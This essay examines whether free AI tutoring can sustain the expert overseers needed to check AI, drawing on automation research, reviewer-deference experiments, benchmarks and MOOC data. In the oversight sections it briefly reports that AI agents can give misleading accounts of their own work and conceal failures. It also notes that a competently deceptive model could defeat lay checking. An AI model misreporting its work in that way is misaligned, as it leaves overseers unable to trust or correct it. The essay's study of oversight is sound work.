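# Will abundant AI tutoring preserve the human expertise needed to oversee AI?

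## The claim, and the steps from free tutoring to a working overseer

An overseer is a person whose job is to monitor and judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system's work or conduct, and who can have the system corrected or stopped when it goes wrong. Good overseers usually need expertise, which is skill built through long practice. It lets them judge work in a field without relying on the system they oversee. AI systems now do much of the work through which people used to build that skill, which puts the supply of future overseers in doubt.

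One proposed remedy is the AI tutor, a conversational AI system designed to teach, usually through hints and questions rather than answers. If good tutors were free, anyone with an internet connection could study medicine, mathematics or programming to a high level. Even a tiny share of several billion learners might then be enough to check and direct advanced AI. An opposing worry, decades older than AI tutors, is that people who supervise automated systems rely on skills they gained by doing the work themselves, and their successors will never have done it.

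### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law calls for it. Intervening can mean correcting one output, halting a process, escalating a case or retraining the system. Overseers need enough understanding of the subject to recognise when to intervene and enough control to do it, so a stop button is not enough on its own.

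Their worked example is a hospital that uses AI to find acute bleeding in CT scans of the head. The software marks suspect regions and gives a probability of bleeding, and a radiologist or emergency clinician reads the scan and decides what to do. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the system's performance over time. The senior radiologist must be able to spot a bleed in a scan that the software passed as clear. The safety officer could do much of the job from statistics, without reading scans, but someone has to supply the correct diagnoses needed to count the software's errors.

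Checking work often takes less expertise than doing it when the result alone shows whether it is correct. For example, a person who could never have found a route through a maze can still confirm that a marked route reaches the exit. But much of what AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) produce can't be checked this way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that reviewing outputs alone misses errors, and that a person who approves an agent's steps must assess each one "as a task expert". They add that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that conceal failures. An overseer who has to ask the agent whether its work is sound therefore provides no check on it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) relayed a milder version of the point from a conference talk, that people who lack a rich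 set of concepts can take only a limited part in moving a project forward.

### Karpathy's perfect tutor

The hope of a personal tutor for everyone was already widespread in 2024. Salman Khan, founder of the free teaching site Khan Academy, predicted in a book that AI would give every student an affordable tutor, and two reviewers debated his forecast in Education Next's *AI Tutors*. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy imagined bots that could "personally tutor all 8 billion of us on demand", and interest.co.nz's *AI pioneers want bots to replace human teachers* quoted him skeptically. Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI and ran AI at Tesla. He returned to OpenAI in 2023 and left a year later to start an education company, Eureka Labs (Fortune, 2026). He made the argument most clearly in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade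 away*.

Karpathy began with his own attempts to learn Korean. He studied alone on the internet, then joined a class of about ten in Korea, then switched to a one-to-one tutor. After a very short conversation, the tutor knew what he did and didn't understand, and from then on gave him work that was neither too hard nor too trivial. "I felt like I was the only constraint to learning," he told Patel.

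From this he generalized that most people learn so little because they "bounce" off material that is too easy or too hard, feel bad, and stop. He considered finding the right next material for each learner a solvable technical problem. Most people who sign up for a free online course never finish it, which looks like evidence against this account. Patel suggested, and Karpathy agreed, that these courses demand so much motivation because they have no obvious way in and learners easily get stuck.

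Karpathy then compared studying after AI does all the paid work to going to the gym. Machines move heavy objects, so nobody needs the strength, but people still lift weights because it is fun, healthy and makes them attractive to others. "You'll go to school like you go to the gym," he said. Patel added that almost nobody a hundred years ago could bench-press weights that are now common, and he credited systematic training for the change. Karpathy expects that with a perfect tutor, anyone will speak five languages and know the basic undergraduate curriculum, and the most gifted will go much further than today's geniuses.

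The gym comparison supports part of this, since gyms show that people will train a capacity no employer pays for. But many people who live near a gym never go. A student can also easily mistake reading an AI system's solution for learning, whereas nobody mistakes watching a machine lift a barbell for exercise. Karpathy's evidence about pitch comes only from his own experience, and he was an unusually keen learner. He told Patel that he loved school and stayed through a doctorate, while many people hate it and want to get out.

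Karpathy's hopes are mostly about human flourishing. Patel raised the question of whether education was also supposed to keep humanity in control of AI, and Karpathy replied that this is eventually "a bit of a losing game". He expects a "transitional period" in which people who understand a lot can stay in the loop and advance things. In the long term, he thinks that role probably goes away, and knowing things might become a sport, like powerlifting. This leaves the limited claim that tutoring can keep enough people skilled enough to oversee AI for as long as human judgment still adds something.

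Tutoring can only produce useful overseers if students finish training before AI surpasses human experts. In 2025, Karpathy thought AI agents would need about a decade to become dependable workers. Estimates since then vary widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), two forecasters disagree about the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Ege Erdil puts it at around 20% and Daniel Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A student who enters university in 2027 and goes on to a doctorate would finish in about 2036. On Kokotajlo's odds, that is probably too late to have better judgment than the strongest systems, and an AI tutor would matter mainly to people already well into their training. On Erdil's median, the student would have a few useful years before full automation.

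### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation in industrial plants and on aircraft flight decks. Engineers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, but they leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

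Both tasks need skills and knowledge that people lose when automation does the work. Physical control skills decline without use, so a once experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a beginner. This matters most at take-over, when something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they develop it only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge doubted that classroom theory could fill the gap, because people will probably not understand or remember much of it without practical exercises.

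The first people to monitor an automated plant are its former manual operators. Bainbridge reported "some concern" that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators could not be expected to have. The wording is cautious, and the paper is a short piece of reasoning about process control, with no data on successive generations of operators. Still, it separates two kinds of loss that people often confuse. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice, while failure to form skill means never acquiring it because a machine did the practice. A refresher course may repair deskilling, but someone who never formed the skill would have to learn it from the start.

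Mitchell and colleagues apply both to AI agents, and warn that users may never develop the foundational skills they would need to become experts in the tasks they delegate. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article from July 2026, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI without writing any. At some point that lawyer loses the ability to sense when a necessary clause is missing.

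Bainbridge did propose remedies, including a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The paper's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

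There is some reason for optimism here. A free tutor could make expensive training cheap, and a tutor that sets and corrects exercises is much closer to Bainbridge's practice with feedback than to the classroom theory Bainbridge distrusted. But *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea that a solution can increase the problem to the standard tools of safety engineering, including training. Bainbridge also described a problem that no tutor can solve, forty-two years before Karpathy described the same one as a losing game. If a computer makes the decisions because human judgment is not adequate to them, a person asked to say which decisions are acceptable "has been given an impossible task".

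### Five steps

Between a free tutor and a working overseer a person has to get through five steps:

1. Access: the person can use a capable tutor at a price they can pay.
2. Take-up: the person actually uses it, and uses it enough. As a measure, take-up is the share of people with access who use a tool, and how much they use it.
3. Completion: the person keeps going until they reach a passing grade. A completion rate is always a share of some stated group, such as everyone who registered or everyone who paid, and the choice of group can change the figure enormously.
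4. Unaided performance: the person can do the task well when nobody lets them use AI. The way to find out is an AI-free evaluation, a supervised test or contest that bars AI help.
5. Staying in an oversight role: the person gets a job judging AI systems, remains in it and keeps the skill up.

Access has moved fastest. In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that no AI model came close to the Korean tutor and that it was not yet the right time to build one. By March 2026 he thought AI agents could explain his code to learners with endless patience and at each learner's level. According to a lightly paraphrased transcript posted by Paradžik (*Andrej Karpathy on the future of education*, 2026), he could still explain things a little better himself but felt he was losing that contest. In June 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further, saying in an interview with Reason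 (*Anthropic co-founder*, 2026) that a universal teacher now exists and that people can talk to it for $0 a month.

Karpathy's theory of badly pitched material concerns take-up and completion. If he is right, better tutors should raise both by a lot. If people mostly stop because they are short of time or would rather do something else, better tutors will change little. Failure to form skill affects unaided performance, while deskilling affects the oversight role. The oversight step also depends on what other work skilled people could do, because expertise in AI does not by itself put anyone in a job overseeing it. In May 2026, for example, Karpathy joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses the company's model, Claude, to speed up research on training new models. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he plans to return to education "in time".

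An invented example shows how improving the result at one step can worsen the result at the next. A company offers 100,000 people a free tutor that teaches them to find security flaws in computer code. Of these, 10,000 use it regularly, 1,000 pass the course, 400 can find flaws without AI, and 40 are still in practice and working as overseers five years later. The company then changes the tutor to point out the flaw whenever a learner hesitates. This makes the course easier to pass, and the number who pass doubles to 2,000. But they have had less practice at searching, and only 300 can find flaws without AI, which leaves a quarter fewer possible overseers.

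The same made-up shares also show why the optimistic case is worth taking seriously. Forty in 100,000 is a very low yield for a course, but at that rate a billion people with access would produce 400,000 overseers. Two things could make the actual number lower. The next billion people may be less interested than the first 100,000, who perhaps sought out such a tutor. And the number of oversight jobs depends on what companies and governments will pay for, however many people have learned to do them.

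### Telling what the tutor did from who used it

Suppose the 1,000 people who passed the original course find far more flaws than the 90,000 who never opened it. The tutor may have taught them, or they may already have been working programmers when they began. The second explanation is a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who joined them rather than from what was done to them. Selection effects are a risk in every comparison of people who chose to use a tutor with people who did not.

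A randomised trial avoids this selection effect by offering the tutor to one group picked by chance and withholding it from another, so that on average the groups start out alike in talent, free time and keenness. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the offer of the tutor caused the difference. The comparison has to include everyone offered the tutor, even those who ignored it, because counting only those who used it would bring the selection effect back.

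Tests use different scales, so researchers often report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. When scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. On a test with an average of 60 and an SD of 10, a gain of 3 points is 0.3 SD. Good one-to-one human tutoring produces a gain of about that size, which would move a pupil in the middle of a class of 100 past roughly a dozen classmates. That figure is an average over ordinary learners, but the optimistic case depends on a few people at the far end of the range, and we can infer very little about them from an average.

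## What expert reviewers catch and miss: teachers, doctors and lay judges

Training more experts preserves oversight only if experts catch mistakes in AI systems' work that other people miss. Researchers have tested this by giving reviewers faulty AI output and recording what they did. Training does seem to help people see errors that a layperson can't, but trained people also let through errors that were easy to see.

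### Greek teachers and a wrong mark

The standard reassurance when companies and governments use AI in decisions is that "a human will check the AI's work", the economist Rigissa Megalokonomou told Monash University's *AI blind spot*. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 working teachers across Greece. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise in the subject that teacher taught, a list showing which of its five answers were right and which were wrong, and a mark of 5 out of 10 that somebody else had already given it. The teachers then entered the mark they thought it deserved.

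The mark of 5 was always wrong. About half the teachers saw an exercise with four right answers, for which the fair mark was 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw an exercise with one right answer, for which the fair mark was 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers also randomly attributed the 5 to either a human colleague or an AI grading system, keeping everything else the same.

Goulas and colleagues measured a "grading fairness gap", the distance in either direction between the teacher's mark and the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3. When the 5 was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points under the human label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, such as subject, county and experience, the researchers estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50).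 They report this as a 22% increase, which refers to the average gap on harsh marks, not to the number of teachers who missed the error. When the 5 was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label, a difference that chance could easily explain.

Most of the failure had nothing to do with AI. As Silicon Canals pointed out, teachers who thought a colleague had set the harsh mark still missed the correct answer by about 1.4 points, even though finding it took only one subtraction. Some may have done so deliberately, since several wrote afterwards that they take a pupil's illness, learning difficulties or home life into account, but that can't explain why the label made a difference.

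These teachers were also reluctant to let AI do the grading, with an average willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. They rated the AI grader's ability below the human's, but the gap was smaller when the AI's mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took severity as a sign of competence. However, the teachers gave these ratings after marking, and a teacher who has just let a mark stand has a motive to think well of whoever set it. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups are uncertain.

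The survey took a median of 7.2 minutes and no real pupil's grade depended on it, so teachers might be more careful in ordinary marking, or more tired. It isolates deference, because finding the right mark required only counting to five, and extra tutoring in physics or history would not have helped. In terms of the five steps, a person who performs well unaided can still fail as an overseer.

### Skin diagnosis by doctors and lay people

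Knowledge matters more when the reviewer has to find the error in the material itself. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested 623 people with no medical background and 153 primary care doctors, who treat skin complaints but are not skin specialists. The study, by researchers from MIT, Columbia and elsewhere, appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026.

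Each lay participant looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An AI system gave its own verdict, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. People were right 69.7% of the time without it and 75.8% with it. Accuracy rose most, by 7.7 percentage points, among those who also received an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, these people's accuracy rose by 13.4 points, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points. Their overall accuracy rose only because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If they had deferred to the same extent to an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time, they would have been less accurate than with no help.

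The doctors had a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph that could show any of more than thirty conditions. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The AI was right in about four cases out of five, and seeing its suggestion raised their accuracy by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions had almost no effect on them. Xu's explanation in Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the AI's explanation to form an opinion.

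This is less encouraging for expertise than it sounds. Doctors who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose when the advice is bad. They also passed over a lot of good advice. Their first choice was right in about a third of cases, even with help from an AI that was right in about 80%. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier experiment with professional radiologists, found that they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with them than without. A reviewer who distrusts everything will reject the AI's errors, but only by rejecting its good advice as well.

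The lay people and the doctors did different tasks, so their results aren't directly comparable. Xu and colleagues therefore gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the doctors did, whether it was right or wrong, and a larger share of them got cases right only when the AI did. This is the study's best evidence that medical experience protects against AI errors, though a selection effect could explain some of the difference, because people who stay in medicine may differ from students in other ways.

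The protection also depended on whether doctors committed to a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Among doctors who received language-model explanations, the share who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis first. Xu told Columbia DBMI, in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that the effect was visible "even among physicians".

Warning doctors about AI's failings does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group's suggestions contained serious deliberate errors, and the other's did not. The group with the flawed suggestions scored about 14 points lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to Bhargav Patel's newsletter *AI-Rx*. That difference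 may overstate the harm, because correct suggestions may have helped the other group. The balance looks worse for beginners. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy among 111 novice medical students, while correct explanations did not significantly improve it.

### Lay judges of a model that is usually right

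Scalable oversight research studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Researchers hope that a good procedure could partly replace expertise. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried two simple procedures on people who knew that a model was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. On their own they were right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. They then questioned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model that had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, compared with the 75% they would have scored by copying the model's answers.

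Half of these people first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, and did better in the cases where the model was wrong. In 72 cases, someone reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 40 of these, the person drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's replies. In another 20, the model now supported the right answer. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a competently deceptive model, or one whose mistaken claims are consistent.

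The second experiment gave people far more time, with 106 paid freelancers each answering 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes checking it on the web without AI help. GPT-4 was a stronger model than the first experiment's, but its answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%, so checking did no better than accepting every GPT-4 answer would have.

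After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. One participant, defending a wrong answer, had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes. They say the bias may be weaker among expert judges. Someone who knows the field would have a better idea of what contrary evidence should look like and where to find it.

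Ten other people answered the same questions using only the web, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, so this is weak evidence, but it is what we would expect if seeing a model's answer first pulls both good and bad judges towards the model's own level.

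### Knowing things the model does not

Human judges had done better in an influential 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who talked to a model beat both the model alone and people alone. Bowman's team thought that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues re-examined the transcripts and found that people did best when they asked the model nothing. On questions of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer, against 5.6 when the answer was wrong.

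This suggests that people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions could lead to both long conversations and wrong answers. The strategy also can't explain the success of people in the same experiment who answered questions about long stories they had no time to read. But it is plausible for factual questions. If people use this strategy and can tell when they know the answer, the pair's score is the model's score plus the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong.

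Suppose a model answers 75 of 100 test questions correctly. A person knows the answers to 40 of the questions, including 10 that the model gets wrong, and trusts the model on the rest, so together they score 85. If a new version of the model also gets those 10 right, it scores 85 alone, and the person no longer raises the score despite knowing as much as before.

Oversight often requires expertise, because non-experts can't see some errors. But expertise is never enough, because an expert can see an error and still defer to the model. An expert's corrections also become less useful as the model's knowledge expands to include what the expert knows. A tutor that teaches people what is already in the model's training data will produce overseers whose corrections become less useful fastest.

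### Experts and models on doctoral-level questions

GPQA, a test of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, shows how far this has gone in science. According to its abstract, as reprinted by LLM Stats, people who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised later. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Guessing would have given 25%. Specialist training was therefore worth about 31 points, even against skilled people with web access. The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%.

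Models overtook the experts within about a year, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). By late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, which uses the 198 hardest questions. Vals AI, in *GPQA Diamond* (2026), recorded top scores of about 95% on 1 September. It has stopped running the test on new models because scores have little room left to rise.

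Artificial Analysis prints the experts' 65% beside the Diamond scores, but that figure is for the full set. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that the Diamond questions are those that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. New experts would probably do somewhat better than 65% on them. Even so, the gap is large enough that when an expert and a model disagree, the model is more likely to be right. Suppose that an expert is right 74% of the time and a model 96%, and that their errors are unrelated. Only the model will be right on about 25 questions in 100, and only the expert on about 3. An expert who overruled the model at every disagreement would make the results much worse. To be useful, the expert has to tell those 3 questions from the other 25.

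Experts still have more to add in other fields. On *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of research problems in materials science, GPT-6 Astra gets 53.7% of the available score. A much smaller model with extra training in the field gets 55.4%, which suggests that some of what GPT-6 Astra lacks can be taught. In June 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score of 44 models on *Pre-Flight* (2026), a test of aviation operations knowledge. It scored 82.7%, compared with an informal estimate of about 95% for experts. GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

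These gaps may close quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that where models have overtaken experts, they have repeatedly gone from well below expert level to above it in one to two years, which is shorter than most degree courses.

### Which parts of oversight still need field knowledge

Experts do more than answer exam questions. To oversee an AI system, they also have to decide what it should do and what would count as doing it well. People often have information for these decisions that the model lacks unless someone supplies it. The radiologists who gained nothing from AI predictions did improve when they received contextual information about the patient, and the Greek teachers knew that a pupil's absence or illness could matter to a mark. Overseers need some knowledge of the field to see which facts about a patient or pupil are relevant, but they may have to supply less of this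 information as organisations connect AI systems to their records.

How much a reviewer needs to know depends on what other ways there are to check the answer. If a computer can verify a mathematical proof step by step, the reviewer mainly has to make sure that the proof establishes the intended statement. Other AI systems may be able to point out errors that a person would miss. Without such aids, someone has to recognize the melanoma in the photograph, and the lay participants' results show what happens when that person can't. Expertise matters most in these cases, which are also where a stronger model erodes it fastest. Procedures can protect some of the expertise that remains. For example, Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's, which takes little effort and keeps the two judgments independent.

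Weighing evidence about the system is a different skill. It involves judging how often the system is wrong, on which kinds of case, and whether a test it passed resembles the work it will do. Most of this is statistics and experimental design, and medical training does not guarantee skill in either. DHInsights reported experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. The doctors thought the treatment helped even when patients recovered just as often without it, and they were no better than lay people at noticing that the classification was wrong.

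Recchia and colleagues depended on others for the correct answers, as does the hospital safety officer who counts the software's errors. Specialists in law, surgery and Lojban wrote or verified their questions. But a few specialists were enough for an experiment with more than a hundred judges, and the same test could be reused on later models until it became too easy for them. Oversight that relied mainly on such tests would need far fewer experts than having a trained person review every decision. That helps the optimistic case for free tutoring, but those few experts would have to meet a higher standard, because they would need to write questions that the strongest models still get wrong and be sure of the answers themselves.

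## Free university courses from Harvard and MIT, 2012 to 2018

Experts able to test the strongest models have probably spent years in advanced study. Since 2012, people have been able to start that kind of study for free on edX, a website founded that year by Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It offers massive open online courses (MOOCs), which are university courses that any number of people can join, with recorded lectures and computer-marked exercises. Daphne Koller, co-founder of the rival site Coursera, hoped to find students among people universities had never reached.

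MOOCs are probably the largest test so far of what people do when good teaching is free. The Harvard and MIT courses are unusually well documented because the two universities let researchers study their records.

### From registration to a passing grade

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente (2019), in *The MOOC Pivot*, analysed every course that Harvard and MIT ran on edX up to May 2018. There were 261 courses, run a total of 565 times, with 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people. On average, 52% of the people who registered for a course never opened it. The researchers call the rest participants and calculate completion rates from them. The table covers the last year, June 2017 to May 2018.

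| Group | Participants, 2017–18 | Passed | Completion rate | Rate in 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who opened a course | 980,589 | 30,650 | 3.13% | 4.96% |
| Said in a survey that they meant to finish | 42,005 | 6,478 | 15.42% | 11.51% |
| Paid for a certificate | 46,326 | 21,321 | 46.02% | 44.23% |
| Did not pay | 934,263 | 9,329 | 1.00% | 4.73% |

The last row is the total minus the payers. A person who opened three courses counts three times, and someone who both paid and meant to finish appears in two rows.

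If 1,000 people register for a course, about 480 open it. At the 2017–18 rates, 23 of those pay for a certificate, and 10 of the 23 pass. About 5 of the 457 who don't pay also pass, making 15 in all. The 480 is based on an average across courses over all six years, with small courses counting as much as large ones, while the other rates pool everyone who took part in 2017–18. Using only that year's registrations gives a similar result, at most 18 passes per 1,000.

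Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that six years of spending on course development and research did not meaningfully improve completion. The completion rate for people who paid stayed between 44% and 56%, while the rate for everyone else fell sharply. People who had not paid passed courses 57,282 times in 2013–14, but only 9,329 times four years later. edX stopped giving free certificates in December 2015. Some people who would once have finished for free presumably paid instead, and the list of courses also changed, but the timing suggests that many learners had been working for the certificate as well as the knowledge. A free AI tutor that teaches well but offers no certificate would resemble edX's free option after 2015.

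Karpathy's theory that people give up because the material is too easy or too hard for them fits later dropouts better than early ones. *Persistence Patterns in Massive Open Online Courses (MOOCs)* (Evans, Baker and Dee, 2016) followed more than two million registrations in 44 Coursera courses. Participation fell steeply in the first week and more gently afterwards. Badly pitched lessons may explain some of that first-week fall, but they can't explain why half of edX's registrants never opened the course. Among Coursera students who had kept going for some time, a smaller share earned certificates in courses with prerequisites than in courses without them, as we would expect if some of them got stuck. A patient tutor could help those students, but they had already got past the point where most people leave.

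Most people did not register for another course the year after they joined. The share who did fell from 38% of those who first registered in 2012–13 to 10% of those who first registered in 2016–17.

### Who finished

Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente also grouped registrations by the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines a country's health, education and standard of living. In 2017–18, countries in the "very high" group had 55.6% of enrolments and 68.7% of certificates. The least developed countries had 3.2% of enrolments and 1.4% of certificates, or 298 certificates. Three years earlier, they had earned 1,244 from slightly fewer enrolments. Certificates per 1,000 enrolments fell less steeply in rich countries, from about 35 to 15, than in the poorest, where they fell from 26 to 5.

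The end of free certificates may have widened the gap in completion between learners in developed and developing countries. Gershon, Ruipérez-Valiente and Alexandron (2021) tested this on MIT's courses in *MOOC Monetization Changes and Completion Rates*. They left out English-speaking countries, so that language would not distort the comparison, and calculated the odds of completing a course (the number of learners who completed it divided by the number who didn't). Before the change, the odds were already 1.53 times as high for learners in developed countries as for those in developing ones. Afterwards the ratio was 1.71, but chance could explain a rise of that size. In the four courses that MIT ran both before and after the change, the gap widened significantly. But four courses is a small sample, and other things may have changed in the same years, so the evidence that the fee widened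 the gap is suggestive at best.

In the United States, free courses showed stratified uptake, a pattern in which richer, better educated or higher-scoring people use a free resource more. Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, matched the addresses of 164,198 American participants in 68 Harvard and MIT courses to census data on neighbourhoods of about 1,500 people. Median household income in the participants' neighbourhoods averaged $69,641, about $12,000 above the national figure. For participants aged 13 to 17, the difference was about $23,000. An extra $20,000 of neighbourhood income was associated with 27% higher odds of taking part, and an extra year of average schooling in the neighbourhood with 69% higher odds.

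Once adults had started a course, their background made much less difference to whether they finished. It still mattered a good deal among teenagers, where those with a parent who had a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate of other teenagers in the same course. Hansen and Reich did not show that income or parental education caused these differences, but their results suggest that a free course can reach people of every background and still widen the gap between them.

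The gap matters less for the supply of overseers than for social mobility, because someone from an affluent family who learns to audit medical AI is as useful as anyone else who learns to do it. But studies cited by Hansen and Reich found that most registrants in the early courses already had a college or graduate degree. Many of the people who finished could therefore have become experts another way, or already were experts, so the number of certificates overstates how many experts the courses added.

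Uptake can also change over time and with the medium. Early research on the television programme *Sesame Street* found that socially advantaged children watched more of it than less advantaged children and learned at least as much from it. Later research, which Hansen and Reich also cite, found that the programme had narrowed a gap in school readiness.

### Whether paying keeps people going

In 2017–18, people who had paid were 46 times as likely to pass as people who hadn't. People already determined to finish may have been more likely to pay, which would be a selection effect. The chance to earn a certificate, which payers had bought, may also have motivated them. If the payment itself motivated them, free tutoring would have a serious weakness.

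A Dutch experiment separated the effect of paying from the choice to pay. Ketel, Linde and colleagues (2014), in *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device*, worked with a company that sold small-group tutorials, mostly in statistics and mathematics, to students at four universities. All the students had signed up to pay between €60 and €75 in cash at the first session. When they arrived, each drew a sealed envelope that set the real price at random: the full price, €10 less, only €10, or nothing.

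The final version of *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects* found no support for an effect of price on attendance or performance across the full sample of 339 enrolments. Students who got the tutorials free came slightly less often than those who paid in full, but students who paid €10 came slightly more often. The researchers also asked students whether they would finish a bottle of juice they disliked if it had cost €1, €2 or €5. The answers of 45% suggested that they hated to waste something they had paid for. Among these students, attendance was 11 percentage points lower for those who paid nothing than for those who paid full price, though the difference became clear only in the final session. Price had no detectable effect on exam results, either for these students or for the rest.

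The trial was small and could have missed modest effects. Its students were also already at university and had a teacher in the room. But nothing in the trial comes close to explaining the gap between 1% and 46% on edX.

Evidence from online courses suggests the same, although the prices weren't randomly assigned. *Studying Learner Behavior in Online Courses With Free-Certificate Coupons* (Littenberg-Tobias, Ruiperez Valiente and Reich, 2020) compared four edX courses for teachers and other educators. Two charged $49 for a certificate. In the other two, a donor paid, and every registrant could get a coupon for a free certificate. When certificates cost money, 3% of registrants signed up to earn one, and 41% of those passed. When they were free, 13% signed up and 47% of those passed, so the pass rate was no lower even though about four times the share signed up. Overall, about 6% of registrants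 earned a certificate in the courses where it was free, compared with 1.4% in the others.

The same researchers found the opposite in an MIT programme on quantum computing that cost $3,900. People who paid completed 77% of their enrolments, against 50% for IBM employees who attended free. Much of the difference came from the quarter of free places that went to employees who never opened the course. Among people who opened it, the rates were 85% for those who paid and 68% for those who attended free. But only 32 employees had free places, and they were older and much more likely to have doctorates than the people who paid, so they may also have needed the course less.

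Goli, Chintagunta and Sriram (2022), in *Effects of Payment on User Engagement in Online Courses*, tried to separate the two motives statistically, using data from more than 70 Coursera courses. They estimated that having paid raised engagement by 17% to 20%, but that this effect wore off within a few weeks. The prospect of a certificate raised engagement by only 8% to 9%, but the effect lasted until the learner had a high enough grade to qualify. These studies suggest that most of the gap between payers and non-payers comes from selection, and that payment itself has a small, short-lived effect and the certificate a steadier one. This is good news for free tutoring, because a provider could offer a recognised certificate without charging for it.

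Brief psychological exercises have a worse record. In small trials, students who wrote down when and how they would fit a course into their week were noticeably more likely to finish it. *Scaling Up Behavioral Science Interventions in Online Education* (Kizilcec, Reich and colleagues, 2020) tested this and other brief exercises in courses from Harvard, MIT and Stanford. The team expected a "slam dunk", according to *Massive Study of Online Teaching Ends With Surprising — and ‘Deflating’ — Result* (Young, 2020). The trial randomly assigned 269,169 students in 247 courses to one of the exercises or to none, according to *In intervention study, MOOCs don't make the grade* (Harvard Gazette, 2020). The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

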